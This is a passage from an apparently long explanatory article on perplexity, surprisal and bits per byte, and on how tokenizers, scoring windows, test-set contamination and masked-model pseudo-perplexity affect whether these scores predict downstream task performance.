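# Perplexity and surprisal as predictors of how pretrained language models perform on later tasks

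## Surprisal, cross-entropy and perplexity defined

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Perplexity combines those probabilities, over one or more documents, into a single number, and a lower number means better prediction. Surprisal measures the same thing for a single word. Both measures come from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s.

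Their practical use is in choosing between models. Suppose a laboratory has trained eight models, of different sizes or on different mixtures of text, and wants to know which will be best at answering questions, writing code or summarising documents. Testing all eight on every task is slow and takes a lot of computation, especially if each model needs further training before it can attempt the task. Measuring perplexity takes much less, since the laboratory only has to run each model over a sample of text and record the probabilities. If the model with the lowest perplexity were reliably the best at the later tasks, most of the testing would be unnecessary. The question also matters for policy. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

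### From probabilities to perplexity

Most language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model receives it. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) illustrates this with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a short passage about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It keeps "valley" whole and splits "unicorns" into "unic" and "orns". At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. After "the unicorns spoke perfect", GPT-2 gave "English" a probability of about 65 percent, "Spanish" about 18 percent and "Latin" about 2 percent.

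The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in light of the tokens before it:

$$s_i = -\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A token that the model was certain of has a surprisal of zero. A token to which it gave no probability at all would have an infinite surprisal. Some of GPT-2's probabilities for the unicorn passage, converted to bits, show the range:

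| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "unic", first occurrence | 0.04% | 11.4 |
| "orns", straight after it | 99.96% | under 0.001 |
| "unic", last occurrence | 31% | 1.7 |
| "spoke" | 0.01% | 13.2 |
| "English" | 66% | 0.6 |

The token "unic" has a surprisal of 11.4 bits when unicorns first appear in a passage and 1.7 bits once the passage has mentioned them. Surprisal therefore depends on the context and the model as well as the token.

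The loss of a model on a text is its average surprisal per token. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss $L$, which is $2^L$ if the loss is in bits and $e^L$ if it is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Both formulas give the same perplexity, but a loss in nats is about 0.69 times the same loss in bits. The unit matters when reading published figures because the common machine-learning libraries compute loss in nats while information theorists usually work in bits, as The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* points out.

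For example, if a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits. These add up to 7 bits, so the loss is 7/4 = 1.75 bits per token (1.21 nats) and the perplexity is $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.36. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same perplexity, because the probability of the whole text is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/128, and the fourth root of 128 is about 3.36.

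A perplexity of 3.36 means that the model did as well, on average, as one choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens at each step. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 on any text. GPT-2's total surprisal on the unicorn passage was 197 bits, including an end-of-text marker. That is 4.2 bits for each of 47 tokens, or a perplexity of about 18.

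Because of the logarithm, the loss rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to the token that occurs. If the third token in the small example had received a probability of 1/1024 instead of 1/8, the loss would have doubled to 3.5 bits and the perplexity would have risen to 11.3, even with the other three predictions unchanged. The exponential makes small differences in loss look larger. Cutting the loss by 0.1 nats lowers perplexity by nearly 10 percent, whatever the starting point.

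### Cross-entropy and the floor under the loss

The name cross-entropy comes from a comparison of two probability distributions. One, *P*, is the true distribution of the language, meaning how often each token really follows each context. The other, *Q*, is the model's estimate of it. The cross-entropy of the two splits into a part that no model can remove and a part that better models reduce:

$$H(P, Q) = H(P) + D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

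The first term is the entropy of the language, its built-in unpredictability. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average surprisal added by using *Q* in place of *P*, and it is zero only when *Q* equals *P*. Nobody knows *P* for a natural language, so researchers estimate the cross-entropy by averaging the surprisal over a sample of real text.

A perfect model of English would therefore still have a loss above zero, which makes a loss figure hard to judge on its own. *The Gradient* contrasts it with accuracy, which has a known best score of 100 percent. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), tried to find the lowest possible loss by having people guess a text one letter at a time. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the reader guessed 89 correctly on the first attempt. From such experiments, Shannon estimated the entropy of literary English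 at roughly one bit per letter when the reader knows about 100 preceding letters. This figure is not directly comparable to the losses above, which are per token.

### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Shannon's guessing game also shows how prediction shortens a text. We can replace every letter the reader guessed correctly with a dash and keep only the letters the reader got wrong, without losing any information. An exact double of the reader, who would make the same guesses, could restore the original by filling in each dash. The better the reader guesses, the fewer letters we need to send.

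Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) shows that no code can use fewer bits per symbol, on average, than the entropy of the source, and that a good enough code can come arbitrarily close to that limit. This result is called the source coding theorem. In Shannon's example, a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, so each letter takes exactly as many binary digits as its surprisal in bits. The text ABCA has the same four probabilities as the worked example above. Its surprisal is seven bits, and its encoding, 0101100, is seven digits long. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the string into codewords in only one way.

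A worse predictor might expect C half the time and A only one time in eight. Its code gives C the short word and A a long one, so ABCA becomes 110100110, which is nine digits long. The total surprisal under this predictor is also nine bits. A lower loss on a text corresponds to a shorter encoding of it.

Real probabilities are seldom powers of one half, and rounding every token up to a whole number of binary digits would waste space. Arithmetic coding avoids this by encoding the text as a single number between 0 and 1. The coder divides that range among all possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. In Skeptric's example, GPT-2 gave the opening word "In" a probability of 1.69 percent, and its slice ran from 0.2803 to 0.2972. The coder then divides this slice among the possible second tokens, and repeats the process for each later token. The last slice is as wide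 as the probability of the entire text, and any number inside it identifies the text. Writing such a number takes about as many binary digits as the text has bits of surprisal. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) gives bounds on the expected length, which is at least the cross-entropy of the whole sequence and at most two bits more. The unicorn passage would take about 1,850 bits at the usual eight bits per character, but 200 would be enough with GPT-2 as the predictor.

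The receiver must have the same model, just as the reader in the guessing game needs a double. Models are large, so compressing one paragraph this way saves no storage overall, but *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that the model's size becomes negligible when spread over enough text.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. It reduced image patches to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. Compressors can also be used as predictors, and the same researchers generated text with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. But according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), models built from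 compressors predict poorly compared with leading language models. That paper proves an equivalence between good compression schemes and good next-token predictors only for a narrower class of "monotone" schemes.

Pachocki relies on this equivalence in describing the first stage of training a modern AI system as training a compressor on a very large body of text. The equivalence is mathematical, but only experiments can show whether a better compressor of text is also better at answering questions or writing code.

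### Pretraining and what comes after it

That first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The result is a base model, which developers usually train further. Fine-tuning trains the base model on examples of a particular task, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

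A downstream task is any task on which researchers test a model after pretraining. Common examples include question answering, translation, coding, and narrower tests such as judging whether a review is favourable or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers can prepare a model by fine-tuning it on the task, or they can use few-shot testing, which puts a few worked examples into the prompt (the model's input text) without changing the model. The term "few-shot", as Skeptric notes, comes from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The developers of the earlier GPT-2 had already found that their base model could summarise, translate and answer questions without fine-tuning, which they called "zero-shot" use. Adding "TL;DR:" after an article was enough to get a summary. The method matters when researchers compare loss with task scores, because a few-shot score reflects what the base model can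 already do, while a fine-tuned score also depends on the later training.

Models also differ in what they learn to predict during pretraining. A decoder-only model, such as those in the GPT series, predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the definitions above apply directly. An encoder-only model, such as Google's BERT, learns to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. It does not produce the chain of next-token probabilities that perplexity requires, so Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* calls the measure "not well defined" for such models. Researchers instead use pseudo-perplexity, computed by hiding each token in turn and having the model predict it. An encoder-decoder model, such as Google's T5, reads the full input and then writes an output from left to right. T5's pretraining task, span corruption, is to restore short stretches removed from a text.

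Even among decoder-only models, perplexities are not always comparable. Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, which changes the average surprisal per token, so researchers often report bits per byte instead, which is the total surprisal in bits divided by the size of the text in bytes.

### What perplexity leaves out

Surprisal depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that occurred, not on whether the text is true. If a page states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model that gives "Sydney" a higher probability has a lower loss on that token. Shannon deliberately set meaning aside, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of transmitting messages, and the measures derived from his work also leave it out.

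Averaging can also hide large differences on individual tokens. Suppose a single token in a 1,000-token text carries the answer to a question, and one model gives that token a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. The token's surprisal differs by about 3.2 bits between the two models, but this changes the average by only 0.003 bits per token. The second model could make up that difference by predicting punctuation slightly better in the rest of the text.

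Assigning a higher probability to the right word does not always change a model's answer. A model that raises that probability from 0.51 to 0.99 cuts the surprisal from almost one bit to nearly zero, but if the tester takes the most probable word as the answer, the answer was already right. In the published results for GPT-2, perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles fell from 19.93 for the second-largest version to 18.34 for the largest, while accuracy at choosing the missing noun in passages from children's books went from 93.45 to 93.30 percent. A drop that small, with accuracy so close to the maximum, is no evidence that the larger model was worse at the task, but it does show that perplexity can improve when accuracy does not.

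A base model's loss also does not reflect anything the model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the figure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. He still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that a measure confined to pretraining misses "at least half the picture". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that o3 scored far higher on capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

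## How tokenizers, context and test text change a perplexity score

Two left-to-right language models that predict a text equally well can have very different perplexities. The score depends on the tokenizer, the method of scoring a long text and the choice of text. Encoder-only models such as BERT are scored with pseudo-perplexity, which is a different quantity.

### Counting tokens, words or bytes

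Suppose Model A and Model B each give the 20-byte text "unicorns spoke again" a total surprisal of 20 bits, so both would compress it to the same length. Model A's tokenizer cuts it into four tokens: "unic", "orns", " spoke" and " again". Model B's tokenizer cuts it into eight: "un", "ic", "orn", "s", " sp", "oke", " ag" and "ain". Model A's average is 5 bits per token, a perplexity of $2^5 = 32$. Model B's average is 2.5 bits per token, a perplexity of $2^{2.5}$, or about 5.7. Model B's perplexity is lower only because its tokenizer spreads the same 20 bits over twice as many tokens, so the difference doesn't mean that it predicts the text better.

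Bits per byte avoids this, because the length of a text in bytes is the same for every model. For a text of *n* tokens and *B* bytes, with surprisals $s_i$ in bits and the loss $L$ in nats,

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = \frac{n}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

The right-hand form converts a published loss to bits per byte if the token count is also known. Model A has a loss of 3.47 nats per token and uses 4 tokens for 20 bytes, which gives 0.2 × 3.47 / 0.693, or 1 bit per byte. Model B also scores 1 bit per byte.

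A second option is to divide by the number of words. The example has three words, so both models average 6.7 bits per word, a word-level perplexity of about 102. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes this method for WikiText-103, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles on which earlier researchers had reported perplexity per word. The model predicts its own subword tokens, and the researchers divide the summed loss by the original word count. Word-level scores are comparable only if everyone counts words the same way, and splitting at spaces does not work for languages such as Chinese. Bits per byte also have a limitation, since a model's scores in English and Nepali are on different scales because the usual encoding takes one byte for an English letter and three for a Nepali one.

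*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for measuring perplexity on many kinds of text, recommends giving every model the same tokenizer where possible. It recommends bits per byte only where the tokenizers must differ, partly because that measure does not remove every effect of the tokenizer.

### One string, several possible sets of tokens

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the remaining problem with a vocabulary of six tokens: a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" can be split into tokens in four ways: cab, ca + b, c + ab, and c + a + b. A language model gives some probability to each sequence, and the probability of the string is their sum. The usual score includes only the sequence that the tokenizer produces. If a model gave the single token a probability of 0.30 and the other three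 sequences 0.025 in total, the surprisal of "cab" would be 1.62 bits, but the usual score would be 1.74 bits. The usual score is therefore too high for any model that gives probability to the alternatives, and the error grows with their share of the total.

The number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers can only estimate the sum of their probabilities by sampling. Chirkova and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and for BLOOM, a multilingual model. Including the other sequences usually lowered the loss by less than 0.5 percent. The largest reduction was 2 percent, for GPT-2 on transcribed White House speeches, and BLOOM's loss on Basque fell by 1.3 percent. The researchers suspect that long, rare words explain part of the larger reductions.

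Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, had argued earlier that the standard score should be the full sum over tokenizations. For their models, which were trained on news, this correction was negligible on other news text but lowered perplexity by up to 1.9 percent on abstracts of scientific papers. Perplexity there was about 179, so the loss fell by only 0.4 percent. The correction is small compared with most differences between models, but it means that a 1 percent gap in bits per byte between two models with different tokenizers is weak evidence that either predicts better.

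### Six tokenizers for Nepali

A study of Nepali shows how misleading per-token perplexity can be when tokenizers differ. In *Can Perplexity Predict Fine-Tuning Performance?*, Luitel, Bekoju and colleagues (2024) trained small decoder-only models with the same architecture and a 30,000-token vocabulary, but six different tokenizers. One kept whole words, and one split words into morphemes, their smallest meaningful parts. WordPiece and SentencePiece built tokens from frequent groups of characters. Byte-level BPE (byte-pair encoding), which GPT-2 uses, merged frequent groups of bytes. The sixth tokenizer split words into morphemes and then applied byte-level BPE.

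The researchers then fine-tuned each model on four tasks: labelling parts of speech, recognising names, sorting news articles by subject, and judging whether two texts belong to the same category. The last column of the table gives the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tokenizer | Tokens in a seven-word sentence | Perplexity on held-out text | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphemes, then byte-level BPE | 42 | 3.7 | 0.81 |
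| Byte-level BPE | 42 | 5.9 | 0.83 |
| Morphemes | 15 | 13.7 | 0.83 |
| Whole words | 8 | 97.1 | 0.83 |
| WordPiece | 11 | 116.3 | 0.78 |
| SentencePiece | 10 | 120.6 | 0.88 |

The model with the highest perplexity had the best average score, and the one with the lowest came second to last. The order also varied by task. The lowest-perplexity model was the best at labelling parts of speech, with 0.90 against 0.89 for SentencePiece, but the worst at sorting news articles, with 0.77 against 0.91.

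Splitting text into smaller tokens lowered perplexity in the most extreme cases, such as the morpheme tokenizer. It marks each space between words with an asterisk, and these asterisks made up 48 percent of its tokens. A model can predict them easily, so they lower the average surprisal. But WordPiece and SentencePiece also split words into pieces, and they had higher perplexity than the whole-word tokenizer. A likely reason is that the whole-word tokenizer replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, and every number with another, and it is easier to predict that an unknown word comes next than to predict which word it is.

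The comparison might change if both models were measured over the same unit of text. If each token in the seven-word sentence had its model's average surprisal, the sentence's total surprisal would be roughly 107 bits for the byte-level BPE model and 69 for the SentencePiece model. This reverses their order by perplexity, but one sentence is too little to rank the two models.

Luitel and colleagues conclude that perplexity has "no prediction ability" for fine-tuning results. Because they did not compare the models in bits per byte, their evidence supports only the narrower claim that per-token perplexity cannot rank models with different tokenizers. The models were also very small, with 24 million parameters and a context of 64 tokens, which is about a sentence and a half for the byte-level models. The two morpheme-based models had only a third as much training text as the others.

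### Scoring a long text in pieces

Even when models share a tokenizer, evaluators must choose how to score a text longer than the model's context length, the number of tokens it can read at once. Cutting the text into separate pieces takes the least computation. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document split into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 404 tokens for a model with a context length of 2,048. The model has to predict the opening tokens of each piece with almost no preceding text, even when the piece begins mid-sentence.

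Tokens near the start of a piece of text are harder to predict because the model has little context for them, which Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) call the "early token curse" in *Shortformer*. About 94 percent of tokens have more than 64 others before them when the text is split into pieces of 1,024 tokens, but only about half do when the pieces are 128 tokens long.

The remedy is a sliding window, in which each new piece overlaps the last and researchers count the surprisal only of tokens they have not yet scored. Hugging Face scored one version of GPT-2 on a set of Wikipedia articles both ways. Its perplexity was 19.44 with separate pieces and 16.44 when the window moved forward 512 tokens at a time. That 3-point difference is nearly twice the published gap of 1.6 points between the two largest versions of GPT-2.

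The choice also affects which model looks better. Press and colleagues trained the same architecture with several window lengths and measured each version's perplexity on WikiText-103:

| Window length (tokens) | Separate pieces | Sliding one token at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

When the test text is split into separate pieces, the model with a 3,072-token window leads the model with a 1,024-token window by 0.46 points. With a sliding window, the lead shrinks to 0.05 points. Most of the longer window's apparent benefit came from cutting the text in fewer places.

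Sliding one token at a time was nearly 3,000 times slower for the longest window, so researchers usually move the window further at each step. Press and colleagues got the same perplexity for that model by moving 512 tokens at a time. *Megatron-LM* moves the window by 32. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for testing language models, instead score the text in separate pieces because this takes less computation and because the problem shrinks as context lengths grow. These are all reasonable choices, but perplexities from different methods are not comparable.

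Researchers can score short documents separately or pack several into a single input. Packing lets the model use earlier documents as context for later ones, which can help if they come from the same source. Magnusson and colleagues score documents separately, partly because this is closer to how people use models. Document length still affects the result. Their models had higher perplexity on short posts from the social network Gab than on long threads from the message board 4chan. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the amount of context, and think it has little to do with how well the models fit the content.

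### Test text that was in the training data

Perplexity is meant to measure how well a model predicts new text, so developers hold some documents back from training. However, copies of those documents may remain in the training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that 4.6 percent of the held-back examples in C4, a large collection of web pages, had a near-duplicate in the training set. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, 14.4 percent did. Many of the duplicates were copies of one news story on several sites, or automatically generated pages that differed only in a place name or a date.

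Near-duplicates of test examples in the training data can lower perplexity a lot. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on news sentences, had a perplexity of 10.11 on test examples with near-duplicates and 23.58 on the rest. Its perplexity on the full test set, the kind of score that papers publish, was 21.77, so the duplicates lowered it by nearly 2 points although they affected only about 5 percent of the examples.

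Duplicated text may simply be easier to predict, since much of it follows a template. To test the role of memorisation, the same researchers trained new models on C4 with and without its duplicates. All the models had similar perplexity on test documents with no copies in C4, but the models trained without duplicates had significantly higher perplexity on documents that did have copies. Memorisation therefore accounts for at least part of the effect.

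The remedy is to remove the test text from the training data before training starts. Magnusson and colleagues deleted every training document that shared a paragraph with their test text, ignoring matches on very short paragraphs. Across six training sets, this removed at most 2.8 percent of documents. They did not apply the method to code, where short lines often recur. Checking for copies is harder for outsiders comparing finished models, because it requires access to the training data.

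### The kind of text

Perplexity also varies with subject and style. Cao and Rimell's English model had a word-level perplexity of 16.5 on the news it was trained on, 22.6 on held-out news, 60.2 on Wikipedia and 179.2 on scientific abstracts. These differences reflect both how predictable each kind of text is and how closely it resembles the training data, so comparing a model's perplexity on two texts does not show which one it handles better.

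Comparing several models on the same text avoids that problem, but the ranking can still depend on which text is used. Paloma covers 546 domains, such as a subfield of science, a Reddit forum or a programming language. Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models with the same tokenizer, changing only the training data. Three training sets came entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the other three added curated sources such as Wikipedia and academic papers.

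The models trained only on web pages had extremely high perplexity on some kinds of text. One had a perplexity of 391,171 on a collection of arXiv papers, although the same model can score 14 on a differently processed collection of academic papers. Its vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would have produced a perplexity of about 50,000. The arXiv collection contains a lot of LaTeX, the code used to typeset scientific papers, and the researchers suggest that the filters applied to the web data may have removed such text entirely. Another web-only model reached 21,652 on a programming language for music. The model trained on C4 got worse on 65 domains between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens of training.

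The choice of test text can even reverse a perplexity ranking. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the six models by accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. This ranking had a correlation of −0.77 with the models' perplexity ranking on C4 and +0.94 with their ranking on RedPajama, a mixture of web and curated text, so the two perplexity rankings must have been largely opposite. These correlations are too unstable to show which text better predicts HellaSwag accuracy, because they cover only six models, whose task rankings also shifted during training.

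In Paloma's analysis, a small set of common strings, about 5 percent of the vocabulary, accounted for roughly half of the total loss. Common strings are easy to predict, but they occur so often that their small surprisals add up. Magnusson and colleagues also compared two Pythia models and found that the one with 7 billion parameters had lower perplexity than the one with 1 billion on every domain. The smaller model was still better, on average, at predicting between 8.5 and 32.1 percent of the vocabulary strings, depending on the source, and most of these strings were rare. The larger model's lower perplexity therefore does not show that it was better at predicting a particular technical term or name.

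### When two scores can be compared

For two left-to-right models, a difference in perplexity reflects a difference in prediction under the following conditions:

- Both scores are for the same text, cleaned and formatted in the same way.
- The models share a tokenizer, or the scores are in bits per byte. In bits per byte, a gap of a percent or two may still come from the tokenizers. OpenAI's change of tokenizer raises this doubt about the loss figures it has published.
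- The researchers used the same method for long texts, including the overlap between windows, and treated short documents alike. Models with different context lengths need overlapping windows, or the one with the longer context gains an advantage from having fewer cuts.
- Neither model trained on the test text or on close copies of it.
- The sample is large enough for the gap to exceed chance variation. Magnusson and colleagues aimed for 100,000 tokens per domain and a million per source.

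A comparison that meets these conditions holds for the kind of text in the sample. Extending it to other kinds of text requires scores on those too. The scores should preferably be reported separately, because an overall average gives the most weight to the domain with the most tokens.

Researchers who want to compare training data, not just finished models, need further controls. Magnusson and colleagues recommend feeding the documents to each model in the same order where possible, and reporting the number of parameters and training tokens. Models still in training should be compared at the same fraction of their planned runs, because loss often improves late in a run, when developers reduce the size of each update.

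## Why encoder, encoder-decoder and decoder-only scores are not the same quantity

The scores of two left-to-right models are comparable if the models share a text, a tokenizer and a scoring method. These conditions are not enough to compare them with an encoder such as BERT or an encoder-decoder such as T5, because the losses of those models average surprisal over different tokens, predicted from different context.

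### What each loss averages

In the sentence "The ship left the harbour and sailed out to sea", a decoder-only model predicts "harbour" from "The ship left the", and its loss is the average over every token in the text.

An encoder-only model predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. If "harbour" is hidden, the model can use a later phrase such as "sailed out to sea", which makes the prediction much easier. Its training loss covers only the tokens selected for prediction, about 15 percent of them at a time in BERT. For a fifth of those, BERT's input contains a random word or the original word instead of a blank.

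T5's span corruption also selects 15 percent of the tokens by default, but removes them in stretches that average three tokens. If it removed "left the harbour", the encoder would read "The ship", a marker, and "and sailed out to sea". The decoder would write the marker, the three missing words and a closing marker. In a text of 100 tokens, it removes about 15 tokens in five stretches. The decoder then writes those 15 tokens and six markers, and the loss is the average over all 21. The opening marker is always the same, so it adds almost nothing to the loss. The later ones add more, because the model must predict where each stretch ends.

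The loss also depends on how much text is hidden. Hiding more of it, say 30 percent of the tokens, leaves fewer clues to each missing word, so the loss normally rises even though the model has not changed. A published masked or span-corruption loss is therefore hard to interpret without the settings that produced it.

### Pseudo-perplexity step by step

An encoder's training loss depends partly on which tokens the procedure happens to hide, so researchers who want a single score for a text usually compute pseudo-perplexity. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, do this in four steps:

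1. Make as many copies of the sentence as it has tokens.
2. Hide a different token in each copy.
3. Have the model predict each hidden token from the rest of its copy, and record the surprisal.
4. Add up the surprisals for all the sentences in the text, divide by the total number of tokens *N*, and take the exponential.

For a sentence $W$ with tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and with $W_{\setminus t}$ standing for the sentence without token $t$, the result is

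$$\text{pseudo-perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{W}\sum_{t} \ln p(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})\right)$$

Pseudo-perplexity has the same formula as ordinary perplexity, except that it conditions each token $w_t$ on the tokens after it as well as those before it. Scoring a 20-token sentence this way takes 20 runs of the model, while a decoder-only model needs one.

Salazar and colleagues give the example of the name "San Francisco". GPT-2 gave "San" a surprisal of 7.749 nats, because almost any word could have started the text, and then gave "Francisco" 0.944 nats. RoBERTa, an encoder-only model similar to BERT, gave "Francisco" about the same surprisal, 1.000 nats, but gave "San" only 0.006 nats because its context included "Francisco". GPT-2's total of 8.693 nats would be a perplexity of about 77, and RoBERTa's total of 1.006 nats would be a pseudo-perplexity of about 1.7, even though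 the models did almost equally well on "Francisco", the only word they both predicted from the same context.

The early token curse affects GPT-2 but hardly affects BERT, whose surprisal is roughly the same at every position except the last word. Being short therefore raises a text's perplexity but hardly raises its pseudo-perplexity.

### Why pseudo-perplexity is not the perplexity of any distribution over sentences

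Suppose a language has only eight sentences, all equally likely. Each has two words, and no word appears in more than one sentence, such as "dogs bark", "birds sing" and "fish swim". A perfect decoder-only model gives each possible first word a probability of 1/8, which is a surprisal of 3 bits. The first word determines the second, so the second has a surprisal of 0 bits. The average is 1.5 bits per word, a perplexity of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.83.

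Given "bark", a perfect masked model predicts the hidden word "dogs" with certainty, and given "dogs", it predicts "bark" with certainty. Both surprisals are zero, so the pseudo-perplexity is 1, the lowest possible value. A perfect decoder-only model represents this language equally well, but its perplexity is nearly three times as high.

The masked model's score cannot come from a probability distribution over sentences. The product of its two probabilities is 1 for "dogs bark" and for each of the other seven sentences. These eight products add up to 8, but the probabilities of all possible sentences can add up to no more than 1. For the same reason, pseudo-perplexity, unlike perplexity, does not correspond to the length of an encoding. If it did, each of the eight sentences would take zero bits to send, and the receiver could not tell which one was meant.

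The gap has a simple form for two-word sentences. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the two words, $H$ for entropy, and $I(X;Y)$ for the mutual information, the number of bits that one word gives about the other. The average total for a perfect masked model is

$$H(X \mid Y) + H(Y \mid X) = H(X, Y) - I(X;Y)$$

The first term on the right, $H(X,Y)$, is the total loss of a perfect decoder-only model. In the language above, it is 3 bits, the mutual information is also 3 bits, and the masked model's loss is zero. If the language instead allowed any of the eight first words with any of the eight second words, the words would give no information about each other, and both models would have a loss of 3 bits per word and a score of 8. Pseudo-perplexity leaves out the information that words share, and since that amount varies from text to text, no fixed factor converts one score into the other.

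A masked model can assign a valid probability to a sentence if the tester masks every word and then reveals them one at a time. In the eight-sentence language, its surprisal would be 3 bits for the first word and 0 for the second, like the decoder-only model's. But BERT's training masks only about 15 percent of tokens, so it includes few fully masked sentences, and the number of masks also gives the model the sentence's length.

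### Comparing each score with its own floor

The entropy of a real language is unknown, so it is hard to tell how much of the score gap between two model families comes from one having an easier task. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) avoided this problem by making an artificial language in *Transparency at the Source*. They derived a grammar of about 2.5 million weighted rules from 500,000 sentences of book text and used it to generate 7.5 million training sentences. Because they knew the exact probability of every sentence, they could calculate the best score any model could reach. They trained small models of five designs, all with the same tokenizer.

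| Model design | Direction | Score | Lowest possible score | Excess over the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Left to right | 192.8 | 183.1 | 5.3% |
| OPT | Left to right | 194.2 | 183.1 | 6.1% |
| DeBERTa | Both sides | 71.1 | 63.9 | 11.3% |
| RoBERTa | Both sides | 71.8 | 63.9 | 12.4% |
| BERT | Both sides | 71.9 | 63.9 | 12.5% |

The masked models scored far lower, but the left-to-right models came closer to the best possible result. The left-to-right models' probabilities also explained more of the variation in the true log probabilities, about 97 percent against 93 percent for the masked models. Ranking the five designs by raw score would therefore put them in the wrong order.

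Some of the difference may come from size, since the left-to-right models had 12.7 and 15.6 million parameters and the masked ones had 9.5 to 10.7 million. The left-to-right floor was also calculated from only 1,100 tokens, because the calculation was very slow. In a separate experiment, the masked models stopped improving at about 500,000 training sentences, while the left-to-right models learned more slowly at first but kept improving with more text.

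Dividing each score by its lowest achievable value puts pseudo-perplexity and perplexity on a common scale, but only where that value is known. It is not known for English or Nepali, so a pseudo-perplexity of 70 and a perplexity of 190 could belong to equally good models.

### Words that the tokenizer splits

Pseudo-perplexity has a further problem with words split into several tokens. If the tokenizer splits "unicorns" into "unic" and "orns", the model predicts "unic" with "orns" in view and then "orns" with "unic" in view, so each token makes the other easier to predict. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf, 2023) shows that this makes words outside the model's vocabulary look much more predictable than they are.

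Suppose the context leaves 1,024 equally likely names for a character, and the tokenizer splits each name into three pieces that occur in no other name. The true surprisal of the name is 10 bits. There are several ways to hide its pieces:

| Pieces hidden for each prediction | Surprisal of the three pieces (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Only the piece in question | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| The whole name | 10 + 10 + 10 | 30 |
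| The piece in question and those to its right | 10 + 0 + 0 | 10 |

Hiding one piece of the name at a time counts none of the uncertainty, while hiding the whole name counts it three times. Kauf proposes the method in the last row. In her tests it did better than the other two, and its scores agreed better with those of left-to-right models.

Bits per byte allows comparison between left-to-right models with different tokenizers, but not between masked models scored one token at a time. For these masked models, splitting a word into more tokens lowers the total surprisal as well as the average, and dividing by bytes or words does not recover the surprisal that the method leaves out. Salazar and colleagues recommend comparing pseudo-perplexities only between models with the same vocabulary, which rules out comparing even BERT with RoBERTa. They suggest dividing by the number of words to reduce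 the problem, but this corrects only for the difference in token count.

### A speech-recognition test

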